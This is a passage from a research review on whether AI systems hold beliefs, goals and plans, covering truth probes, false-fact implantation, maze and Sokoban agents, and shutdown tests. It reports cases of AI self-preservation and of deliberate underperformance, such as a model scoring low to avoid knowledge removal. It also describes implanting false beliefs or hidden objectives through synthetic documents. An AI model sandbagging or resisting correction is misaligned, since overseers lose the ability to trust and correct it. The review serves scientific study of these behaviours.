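Giving the model a goal, or putting its goal in conflict with what people wanted, usually increased misconduct. When either change had a large effect, the effect was in the expected direction 92% of the time. Threats to the model had less consistent effects, and whether the misconduct would achieve its purpose made little difference. It should make a difference if a model is acting in order to survive, so this is some evidence against a survival drive, though not strong evidence, because the cues about whether an action would work were often subtle and the models may have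 missed them.

The UK AI Security Institute's summary for general readers, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, treats the findings as support for the view that such behaviour partly reflects genuine misalignment. The paper is more cautious, with good reason. In one scenario, some Claude models failed to send an email as instructed far more often when goals conflicted, but often this was because they had stopped to ask the user for clarification, which is weak evidence of misalignment.

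The fitted effect of a threat is only an intervening variable, but Järviniemi and colleagues also write about hidden properties, such as a propensity for self-preservation, which would be hypothetical constructs. They acknowledge that they did not manage to build or test an explicit account of what the models believed or what outcomes they were pursuing.

Gerson and Aditya, in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, examined a different apparent case of self-preservation. They gave models an arithmetic test and documentation saying that any model scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would have knowledge removed. DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, though it could do far better. Its reasoning often quoted a line about wanting to find out whether the model could be deployed, and inferred that the user wanted a low score. Gerson and Aditya removed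 the line and made the consequences less prominent. The share of runs with low scores fell to 4.2% for R1, and from 31.6% to zero for o3.

They took this to show that the models had misunderstood the user. But the new version also made the threat easier to overlook, which would make low scores less common even if the models had been protecting themselves. In a companion study, *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson recognise that it is generally hard to know what a change to a prompt changes. In the discussion of that study, one of them also regretted stating the conclusion about o3 so strongly, because they had not seen its full reasoning.

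The companion study also found that one motive can hide another. The researchers asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve a funding email for a company whose main client used its product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. The model warned the investors in 65% of runs. Changing the country to Sweden did not affect this rate at first, but lowered it somewhat once the researchers had removed several other reasons for concern. A strong tendency to follow instructions could hide a weak drive to survive in the same way, so perfect compliance in Google DeepMind's test does not rule out such a drive.

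*Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper from the same line of research, reports more success in identifying a more ordinary motive. Its experiments indicated that a related model, Kimi K2 Thinking, took shortcuts because it was disposed to choose whatever required less effort. They could not establish whether the model believed it was going against the user's wishes. Since nobody could check the model's motive directly, the researchers relied on agreement between independent experiments.

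In all of these experiments, researchers change what a model reads and observe what it does. Gupta and colleagues accept that such changes can identify a cause in the prompt, but a claim about an internal cause needs an intervention on the network itself. One reader of Google DeepMind's report suggested looking for an activation pattern that corresponds to avoiding shutdown. If researchers found one, they could suppress it, keep the instructions the same, and see whether the model still resisted shutdown, both during a task and after finishing it.

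## Truth probes and implanted facts: beliefs in language models

Beliefs are easier to look for inside a network than goals like avoiding shutdown. Researchers can write thousands of simple true statements that a capable model almost certainly has information about, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and match them with false ones. If the model represents whether a statement is true, its activations should differ between the two groups. A truth probe is a classifier trained to find that difference.

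### Building a truth probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, began with 1,594 sentences about which country a city is in, half of them true. They gave each sentence to a language model and recorded its activations at the final full stop, where the model can draw on every earlier word. Their main model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has 32 layers, and at each layer a sentence yields a list of 4,096 numbers, $h$. From about 1,100 of the sentences they computed the average list, $\mu$, and fitted the formula

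$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot(h-\mu)}}$$

Here $w$ is another list of 4,096 numbers, and $w\cdot(h-\mu)$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Training adjusts $w$ until the formula gives values near 1 for the true sentences and near 0 for the false ones. We can picture each sentence as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space and $w$ as an arrow. The further a sentence lies along the arrow, the more likely the probe is to classify it as true, so researchers call $w$ a truth direction. This direction is a candidate for what Williams and colleagues call the vehicle of a representation, which need not be a single artificial neuron.

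A probe with more adjustable numbers than training sentences can fit almost any set of labels, so researchers need to test it on new sentences. They usually report the AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen true sentence above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that gets everything backwards scores 0. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked whether a probe could create a truth direction by itself. They replaced a model's weights with random numbers and trained four kinds of probe on its activations. The probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on new statements, but all four scored 1.0 with the original weights, so the information came from the model's training.

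Researchers then try the probe on other topics and kinds of sentence. If it still works, they can shift the model's activations along the direction it found. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark did this in 2023. They asked a model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true or false, pushed the model's activations toward "false", and checked whether the right answer became less probable, as it should if it relied on that direction.

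### What else a probe might find

Early work used two approaches. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues searched without labels for a direction whose readings fit together as beliefs should, so that if a statement had a high reading, its negation had a low one. Other researchers, including Marks and Tegmark, trained probes on labelled statements and found that the probes often worked on new topics.

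In 2023 Levinstein and Herrmann tested one of the probes trained on labelled statements on sentences containing "not". Its training data had included statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" but no negated ones. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negations, even after they trained the probe on some other negated sentences. They also objected to the approach without labels, as did Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues that year, because truth is not the only property that a statement and its negation rarely share. For example, if most Westerners believe a statement, they generally disbelieve its negation.

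An invented example shows how such a mistake can go unnoticed. Suppose researchers label 1,000 statements as true or false. Of these, 950 are either true and widely asserted or false and not widely asserted. The other 50 are popular myths and obscure truths. A probe that perfectly tracks what people widely assert will still score 95% when the researchers grade it on truth.

Now suppose that a probe scores 96% for truth. It may side with the truth in all 50 split cases and make 40 mistakes elsewhere. Or it may make no mistakes elsewhere and side with the truth in only 10 of the split cases, following popular opinion in the other 40. If it sides with the truth in $y$ of the split cases, its score for truth minus its score for popular assertion is

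$$\frac{2y-50}{1000}$$

which is never more than five percentage points. Only the 50 split cases can distinguish the two properties, and a random test set of 300 statements would contain about 15 of them. Testing on a new topic doesn't help much if truth and popular assertion agree there too. Researchers have to look for split cases deliberately, as Levinstein and Herrmann did by adding "not".

### Four standards for a belief

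Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling a model's internal representation belief-like, each a matter of degree. Accuracy means the readings from the representation are mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer. Coherence means the readings fit together logically and extend to combinations such as "A and B". Uniformity means the same way of reading the representation works across subjects. Use means the model relies on the representation, along with other information, to produce its output.

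Truth probes easily meet the accuracy standard for simple facts. In the experiments by Poulis and colleagues, the city probe was almost perfect from the fourth layer on. But researchers fit these probes to truth labels, which match the model's beliefs only where the model is right. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring beliefs to be reasonable given what the model has read, which would allow for a model misled by its training text. They chose accuracy instead because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model ought to believe.

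The evidence on coherence has improved since 2023. Poulis and colleagues found that between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on sentences without "not" scored close to 0 on the negated ones. It labelled true sentences false and false sentences true, as it would if it tracked only whether the city and country matched, regardless of the "not". By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of sentence. An experimenter who looked only at an early layer would wrongly conclude that the model had no coherent representation of truth, because the model doesn't finish computing one until later layers.

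Bao and colleagues found that probes also carry over to negated sentences better in more capable models. The probes failed on all six topics tested in Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six in the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The researchers blame the earlier failures on the models rather than on the probes. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar, and they examined only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found that the signal that ignores "not" is still about as strong as the one that takes it into account. Some of the failures may therefore come from the choice of layer. Even so, the objection from negation no longer applies to simple sentences in the better models.

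Uniformity is harder to judge. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of these generally worked on the others. It did not work on sycophancy, where the model gives an answer because the user favours it. The team asked the model science and maths questions, then asked again with a made-up biography of an expert who preferred a different answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a lie. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 at detecting these lies.

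Calling them lies assumes that the model still held its first answer. It may sometimes have changed its mind, which is reasonable when an expert disagrees, and then the probe was right not to detect a lie. Another test is harder to explain this way. The researchers told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so true statements broke the instruction and counted as lies. On these reversed labels, a probe for literal truth should score near 0 and a probe for what the user expects should score near 1. The probes again scored about 0.55, so they did not reliably track either.

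When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the data, it worked well in every domain. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on a single domain fails to find it. But that direction may be only a combination of separate ones. Suppose one activation is high for true statements about cities, another is high for true statements about ethics, and each is zero for everything else. Adding the two gives a direction that works for both subjects, although nothing in the network represents truth in general. A realist about this direction would be much like someone who believes that dark matter is "WIMPs, or axions, or black holes".

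Poulis and colleagues found further limits with sentences that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on these sentences scored 0.82, so the activations contain some information about whether the sentences are true. But a probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on the five-city lists, apparently because the model represents this information in a different direction. Sums with three operations are less informative, because the model may not know the answers. In one condition, even a probe trained on these sums scored only 0.59.

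Poulis and colleagues also found that asking "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement turned the truth direction almost at right angles to the original one. Ying and colleagues give a reason for caution about treating such angles as evidence against uniformity. In their data, activations vary mainly along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions, so two directions can differ greatly in ways that don't affect a probe's readings. The ordinary angle between directions accounted for 56% of the variation in how well a probe transferred from one domain to another, while a measure that gave more weight to the dimensions along which activations vary accounted for 98%. Poulis and colleagues have stronger evidence in the probes' scores. At some layers, probes trained without the question scored much worse on statements that followed it.

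The evidence is weakest on whether models use these truth directions. Ying and colleagues gave a smaller Llama model 1,024 factual questions and compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Pushing the activations along directions specific to one domain raised the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5% on average, while pushing along the general direction lowered it by about 7%. These effects are small and did not reliably change the answers. They also suggest that the model may not use the direction that works best for detecting truth across subjects.

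Even a large effect on the answers to such questions would cover only part of what beliefs do. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model what to take on a rainy day while shifting its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, the representation affects its advice as well as its answers about what is true.

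### Training false facts into a model

To separate what a model believes from what is true, researchers can try to make it believe something false, so that they know in advance which statements are split cases, where the two differ. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried this with 24 false claims, mostly in Llama-3.3-70B. Some were events that could easily have happened, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. Others were subtle technical errors, and a few contradicted basic science, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

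They compared three methods. In the simplest, another model wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each claim, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. They also tried AlphaEdit, which directly changes the weights that link a subject to a fact about it. For the third method, they took each claim, described a world in which it was true, and had another model write 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. They then trained Llama to predict this text, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Other researchers have used this third method to help plant hidden objectives in models.

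One claim was that cakes bake best at 450°F rather than 350°F. The team tested whether the model applied this claim by asking for things like code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast the ovens wear out. They then challenged the claim. In one test, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim over four turns.

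| Test | Persuasive prompt | Direct edit of weights | Training on documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model applies the claim in related tasks | Mostly | Rarely | Mostly |
| Model keeps to the claim when challenged | Often gives way | Gives way | Yes, except for some of the most absurd claims |
| Ordinary truth probe reads the claim as true | Mostly | Mostly not | Mostly |
| Stricter probe fails to detect that the claim is false | No | No | Only for the most plausible claims |

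Training on documents gave the most durable results. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference, and models changed position partway through their reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The false answers usually appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. The probability the original model assigned to a claim predicted success fairly well, with an $r^2$ near 0.6 on most measures.

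A model could pass many of these tests by pretending to believe the claim. Slocum and colleagues told the original model to pretend that a claim was true. It gave the expected answers to direct questions but, unlike the models trained on documents, mostly dropped the claim when told to scrutinise its reasoning. They also trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend, and it no longer asserted the claim when they removed the instruction. By contrast, labelling every training document as synthetic and meant to instil a false belief weakened the effect of training only for the most absurd claims.

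This is good evidence against a role that depends on an instruction. A role that the model kept up in every situation would be harder to rule out, because it would produce the same behaviour as belief. Slocum and colleagues therefore also examined the activations. They trained an ordinary truth probe on 200 general-knowledge questions and applied it to the implanted claims. The probe often classified the false claim as true and the correct fact as false. But it did the same for prompted models, even though they often dropped the claim under pressure. So an ordinary truth probe can't distinguish a lasting belief from something the model accepts only during a conversation.

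The stricter test used Llama-3.1-8B, in which the team implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones. They added 20 topics that they had not implanted, trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics, and tested it on the remaining one. This probe had a good chance of finding a single direction that separated implanted falsehoods from true statements, if one existed. It detected most of the false claims, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

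Even if a probe can tell an implanted claim from an ordinary fact, the model may still believe the claim. The synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe partly detected how normal a text seemed. But it also responded to features associated with hypothetical scenarios, which is closer to what we would expect if the model did not fully accept the claim.

Implanting a claim can also change the probe readings for other facts. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reports that training an 8B Llama model on the claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend on location lowered its score for unrelated true statements from 0.90 to 0.70. Researchers should therefore compare an implanted claim with ordinary facts in the same altered model. *Layer of Truth* (2025) found lasting changes in how models represent well-established facts,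 even after minimal exposure to false statements. Slocum and colleagues needed thousands of documents to change a model's answers, so a model's activations may begin to shift well before its answers do.

### One belief or several states

Researchers know much more about how a model represents simple facts than about any drive to avoid shutdown. They can read the representation from particular layers, they know that it comes from training, and in the better models it handles negation. Training a model on documents can change what it asserts, how it carries out related tasks and what a probe reads, all together. These findings add considerable detail to the description of belief, and they are the kind of evidence a not-yet realist asks for.

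Some of the same experiments suggest that "belief" covers several states. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when the team asked it to find the error in a text about the law, it correctly said that the law was false. A prompted model applied a claim and passed the ordinary probe, then gave the claim up in a debate. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model to treat facts in its prompt much as if it had learned them from documents. The model held to these facts more firmly than an ordinary prompted model, but still gave way when a user kept pushing back. Whether these models believed the claims depends partly on whether a belief must also be stable over time, which Herrmann and Levinstein left open.

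The probe results suggest a similar division. Ying and colleagues edited the activations so that no linear probe could detect one kind of truth. Probes for the remaining kinds still worked perfectly on their own data, but some no longer transferred to one another, so different kinds of truth seem to share some directions and not others. Training can also change how much they share. In the 70B model, probes for other kinds of truth scored 0.74 at detecting sycophantic answers before the model was trained as a chat assistant, and 0.62 afterwards.

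Which test researchers use may determine what they find, as with Benzer's units of the gene. The choice hardly matters for "Paris is in France", because a model will normally assert, apply and defend the claim, and a probe will classify it as true. But there is no single answer to whether the model believes the inverse cube law, and researchers would do better to report which tests it passed. A not-yet realist could take literally the claim that these models represent whether simple statements are true, while suspending judgement on whether the state the probe reads also guides what the model does. That question matters less to philosophers who think belief requires no particular inner state.

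Researchers could test that question directly by taking the model that learned that cakes should be baked at 450°F and pushing its representation of that claim toward "false" while it writes code for the oven. If the code went back to 350°F and the model also stopped defending 450°F in debate, a single state would probably be responsible for both. If only its answers to true-or-false questions changed, the probe would have found something narrower than a belief.

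## Maze and Sokoban networks: goals and plans traced to internal parts

Truth probes don't show whether the state they read also guides what a language model does. Researchers have come closer to answering that question for goals and plans in much smaller networks that play simple games. Many activations in these networks form grids that line up with the squares of the game board, so researchers can often tell which part of the board an activation concerns.

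### Cheese or corner

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to steer a mouse through mazes. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards certain outcomes and adjusts the weights to make the rewarded behaviour more likely. The program gave a reward when the mouse reached a piece of cheese, which was always in the top right corner. The mazes varied, so the network could not succeed by memorising one route.

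In these mazes, a mouse that seeks the cheese and a mouse that seeks the corner behave identically. By Bayes' rule, the relative probability of the two goals after an observer has watched a run $\tau$ is

$$\frac{P(\text{cheese}\mid\tau)}{P(\text{corner}\mid\tau)}=\frac{P(\tau\mid\text{cheese})}{P(\tau\mid\text{corner})}\times\frac{P(\text{cheese})}{P(\text{corner})}$$

Both goals predict every training run equally well, so the middle fraction is always 1, and even a million runs would not help the observer tell which goal the network had. The rewards would not help either, because both goals earned the same amount.

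When Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner, though it still found its way through unfamiliar mazes. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a network stays competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

Moving the cheese rules out one goal, but several others may still fit, and tests like this can only distinguish between goals that somebody has thought of. In the game CoinRun, the coin always lay beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the team put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually skipped it and ran to the end. It might have been heading for the wall, or just moving right. The team then made the wall passable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got that far, which suggests it was just moving right.

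### Channels that follow the cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained versions of the maze network with the cheese placed at random within a larger region around the top right corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined the version trained with the cheese anywhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares. This mouse was less predictable. The team tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese lay outside that region and the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverged at some square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

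Three distances predicted whether the mouse would go to the cheese with 82.4% accuracy. One was the straight-line distance to the cheese from the point where the routes split. Only the number of steps matters for reaching the cheese efficiently, so the team suspects that cheese attracts the mouse more when it is visibly close, even if the path to it is long.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. The team inspected these channels and found 11 with high values at the position of the cheese. To test what the 11 channels did, they copied the values from a run on one maze into a run on another. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, copying them from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Across 200 mazes, it changed the network's preferred move at the fork between the routes in 11% of cases,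 compared with 40% when the cheese was elsewhere in the source maze. The channels therefore affect the mouse largely, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

The team could also redirect the mouse by hand. They set a single activation in one channel, number 55, to a high value, and the mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they took the direct path of $t$ steps to a target square and computed

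$$P_{\text{path}}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{t}p_i\right)^{1/t}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct move at step $i$. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, the average over all target squares was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These are averages per step, not success rates. On a ten-step path with a score of 0.647, the chance of walking straight to the target is $0.647^{10}$, or about 1.3%. With a score of 0.695 it is about 2.6%. (A mouse that takes a wrong turn may still arrive later.)

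The edits worked worst for squares far from the route to the top right corner. Even for easier targets, the mouse sometimes ignored the edit, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track cheese.

Mini and colleagues call the 11 channels goal representations, but "where the cheese is" sounds more like the content of a belief than of a goal. Another of their experiments supports this reading. They recorded how the activations changed when they added cheese to a maze, then subtracted that change while the mouse was running. The mouse became much less likely to head for the cheese, and in most of the mazes they looked at closely, it behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the change a second time did not make the mouse more likely to head for the cheese. These edits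 seem to alter what the network registers about the maze. Whatever makes the mouse approach the place the channels mark must lie further along in the network, and the experiments did not trace it.

### Reading a plan

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a walled grid onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a kind of network that learns the game from rewards, without a built-in planning procedure or model of the game. It runs through its layers several times before each move, and each pass is called a tick. DRC networks solve more levels when they get extra ticks before the first move, as a player who plans would with more time to think, though a large collection of learned reflexes could also produce this behaviour.

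In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the network's plan by training probes to predict, for each square, whether the player would later push a box off it and in which direction. Other probes predicted from which direction the player would next step onto the square. Each of the simplest probes used only the network's 32 activations at its own square. These probes did far better than probes that read the board directly, so they were not simply computing the moves themselves. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

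The activations carry information about moves the player has not yet made. This is some evidence about a plan beyond the behaviour that led people to posit one.

When the team held the player still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, the probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate over those ticks. In some levels, the arrows grew forward from a box and backward from a target until they met. In others, a short route appeared first, and a longer one replaced it when the short one turned out to be blocked. This bears on whether the remaining explanations differ in kind, because a search would be expected to try some blocked routes and then abandon them, while there is no obvious reason a fixed set of reflexes would. The blocked routes are individual examples, though, and the team treats them as suggestive.

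To find out whether the network uses the plan, they built levels with a short route and a longer one. The network normally took the short route. At squares along it, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations, and at the start of the long route they added the direction for the move they wanted:

$$g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+w_k$$

Here $g_{x,y}$ is the list of activations at a square and $w_k$ is the direction the probe learned for class $k$, such as "never" or "right". An intervention counted as a success only if the network then solved the whole level by the long route. For comparison, the team repeated the interventions with directions from untrained probes.

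| Layer | Player takes the long route | Same, untrained probe | Box takes the long route | Same, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The untrained probes often had success rates of almost a third, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can send the player the other way. Their results also varied widely between probes, so the smallest gap in the table, for boxes in layer 1, is the least reliable, but the other gaps are large. The debate over dark matter lacks this sort of observation, which separates two explanations that are both still plausible. If the activations had only recorded the coming moves, changing them should not have led the network to carry out a different solution from start to finish.

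### The parts that build the plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied another DRC network and found that they could read its plan without probes. Of its 96 channels, 59 hold planned moves. For example, a high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. When the team erased what these 59 channels carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't only due to the number of channels erased.

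Editing the channels also changed the network's moves more reliably than using probes did. For box movements, editing the channels produced the intended alternative move 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% using a probe. For the player's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The researchers think the probes partly picked up channels that correlate with the plan but don't affect it.

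Because the plan was so easy to read, they could examine the weights that produce it. The network builds a plan roughly as follows.

1. One set of weights responds to the picture of the board and marks a few squares next to the boxes, the player and the targets.
2. Other weights, which the team calls plan extension kernels, copy each mark to the next square. They extend paths forward from boxes and backward from targets, and turn a corner when a path can't continue straight.
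3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same kernels spread these back along a path that leads nowhere and erase it, so that another path can form.
4. Where two routes would send a box in different directions from the same square, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

The team tested parts of this account by changing the weights. When they removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, two competing routes stayed active together, as step 4 implies. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after the team made the extension kernels 1.4 times stronger. They also found extension kernels and the competition between routes in four separately trained networks.

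Researchers now have a detailed description of this network's plan, including where it is stored, what each part of it means, how it grows and what erases it. They could not have derived the result on the 40 × 40 board from a summary of how the network plays on small ones. Some details are still unknown, including what 21 of the channels do, but these gaps don't put in doubt what kind of thing the plan is. A not-yet realist therefore has no good reason to put off taking talk of this network's plans literally.

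### One goal or several influences

The Sokoban network's goal is harder to trace to a single internal part. The training program rewarded progress on the puzzle and deducted 0.1 for every step, so a network that had learned exactly this goal would value a long path less than a short one. But Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activations along a path do not weaken with its length. The network tends to take the shorter route because paths grow only a few squares per tick, so the shorter one usually connects first. The team exploited this to make the network take the longer of two routes. "It prefers short solutions" fairly describes how the network plays, but the preference comes from the timing of the search, not from any stored value.

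The team nevertheless concludes that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a term Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning. That is reasonable if a search anchored to the target squares counts as having a goal. The evidence is weaker if a goal has to be a separate state that could be pointed at something else, because the targets are built into how the search begins.

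In the maze network, Mini and colleagues find "multiple context-dependent goals". The mouse's behaviour would also fit a single conditional goal, such as "go to the corner unless cheese is close", but the internal evidence gives some support to separate influences. The team could make the mouse more likely to head for the corner by adding activations from a maze with a path reaching further into that corner. In one example, they also subtracted the activations for cheese and got both effects. But subtracting the corner activations did not make the mouse avoid the corner, so the two influences can't both be turned up and down simply by adding and subtracting activations.

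The parts of one trained system can favour different things. The CoinRun agent had one output that chose moves and another that estimated future reward. The training program used the estimate to improve the choice of moves. Neither output favoured the coin. The estimate was highest when the agent stood at the wall, but the other output kept the agent running through it.

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* reports on a network that had to collect up to three coloured keys in a fixed order and then a gem. In its later layers, the same channels encoded all four objects at different strengths, and no object had channels of its own. In a test maze without locks, the agent normally went to the blue key first (93% of the time). Raising every activation in one layer by 4.8 sent it to the green key 94% of the time, while lowering them by 5.8 sent it to the red key only 52% of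 the time. Setting activations to zero over three arms of the maze made the agent choose the fourth. It avoided the zeroed arms whichever object they contained, so these activations seem to mark places still worth visiting rather than particular objects. The paper also notes that large shifts may work through a route that the network does not normally use.

In some agents, researchers have found no stored goal. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a network of about 5 million weights that plays Craftax, a game of survival and tool-making. Probes for the agent's current goal did no better than probes that read the state of the game directly, and pushing the activations along the probes' directions did not redirect the agent. Copying a small set of weights, between 500 and 50,000, from a version retrained for a particular task such as hunting cows did redirect it. The researchers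 interpret these weights as reflexes tied to particular tasks. A more complicated probe might still find a goal, but these experiments gave no internal evidence to support inferring one from the agent's skilful play.

To identify an internal state that realises a goal, researchers would need to find one that predicts what the agent will pursue when its surroundings leave several options open. Changing that state should redirect the agent without changing what it registers about its surroundings, even in situations unlike those where researchers found the state. They would also need to trace how the state affects the agent's choice of moves. The Sokoban work comes close to this standard for plans, but none of these studies fully meets it for goals. The word "goal" may turn out to refer to several real things, as "gene" did.

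### Language models and agents

Language models are far larger, and their activations are not arranged like a game board. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, therefore began with very short plans. They count a model as planning only if an internal state causes it to produce a particular later word and shapes the words leading up to that word. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose "an" over "a" before it produces "accountant".

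Researchers found activity representing "accountant" in the 14-billion-weight version of Qwen-3 before the model had written "an". Removing such activity made "an" less likely. Smaller versions often wrote "a" by mistake, and making the activity five times stronger helped correct this. Neither change had much effect when the right word was "a", probably because the models write it by default. In rhyming couplets, the models often settled on a rhyme early but seldom shaped the line to lead up to it.

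Probes can also find information about rhymes that a model does not use. Ma and Rui (2026) tested models from three families in *Where's the Plan?*. In the larger models, probes could predict the coming rhyme at the end of a couplet's first line, before the model had begun the second. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme up to 63% of the time. It had almost no effect in the other models, because their rhymes still depended on activations at the last word of the first line.

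Choosing a word in advance is much simpler than pursuing a goal through many actions. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to goal pursuit in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, where OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had to find its way to a goal square in a grid that it read as text. Flexible probes located the goal to within about two squares on average. Just before the model answered, a probe could predict its next move 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Longer plans were harder to predict. The best probe got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

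The team also tested whether the model's mistakes fit the map of the grid it seemed to have, which they decoded from the model. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% on average would have been right on the decoded map. They take this as evidence that many errors came from an imprecise map and not from a failure to pursue the goal. But the model's moves were right more often on the real grid (about 87%) than on the decoded map (82.5%), so the decoded map is at best a rough copy of whatever the model uses. Things other than the goal also influenced the model. When the team placed a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, perhaps because keys usually matter in games.

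The interventions were the least successful part of the study. The team replaced the model's activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had worked, had no effect. The model's moves changed only when the team replaced activations in every layer at once, either at the words describing the grid or just before the answer. Replacing the activations in every layer at the words describing the grid is almost the same as giving the model a different grid, so it reveals little about where the model stores its goal.

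*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (November 2026) still describes the use of such methods on language-model agents as limited. Researchers can decode something like a goal and the beginning of a plan from these agents, but they have not yet redirected an agent by changing either one inside the network.

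## Whether "belief" and "goal" name hidden states at all

Researchers who suspend judgement about a model's goal until someone finds it inside the network assume that "goal" refers to something in there. Some philosophers of mind reject that assumption because they think beliefs and goals are patterns in what a system does or would do. On their view, a person can know that a system has beliefs and goals without knowing anything about its parts. Others accept the assumption but think researchers might discover that networks have no beliefs.

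### A coined word and an inherited one

Johannsen coined "gene" because the existing words for hereditary units came with theories he did not want to endorse. "Belief" and "goal" already come with a good deal of theory, since people used them to describe one another long before neural networks existed.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, use the term "propositional modularity" for some of what people ordinarily assume about beliefs. People think of beliefs as separate states, each with its own content, that cause other beliefs and actions. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Alice may have two reasons to go to her office, to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant. People assume that there is a fact about which desire made her go on a given day,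 even if the other would have been enough.

Martens objected that "dark matter" has too little content for anyone to know what they are affirming or denying. That objection fits "gene" in 1909 far better than it fits "belief". The risk with an inherited word like "belief" is that it carries too many assumptions, some of them false of networks. How much this would matter depends on which assumptions are part of the word's meaning and which people could give up. People who use "belief" descriptively still disagree about whether it describes an internal part, so Menon's suggestion that a realist is someone who uses a term descriptively does not settle this.

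### Belief as a predictable pattern

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, starts from two opposing views of belief. In one, having a certain belief is like having caught a certain virus, an internal fact that an outside observer can only make a good guess about. In the other, it is like having style or talent, where the answer depends partly on the questioner's interests. Drawing on both, Dennett thinks that belief is objective but can be confirmed only by attributing beliefs to a system and seeing how well this predicts its behaviour.

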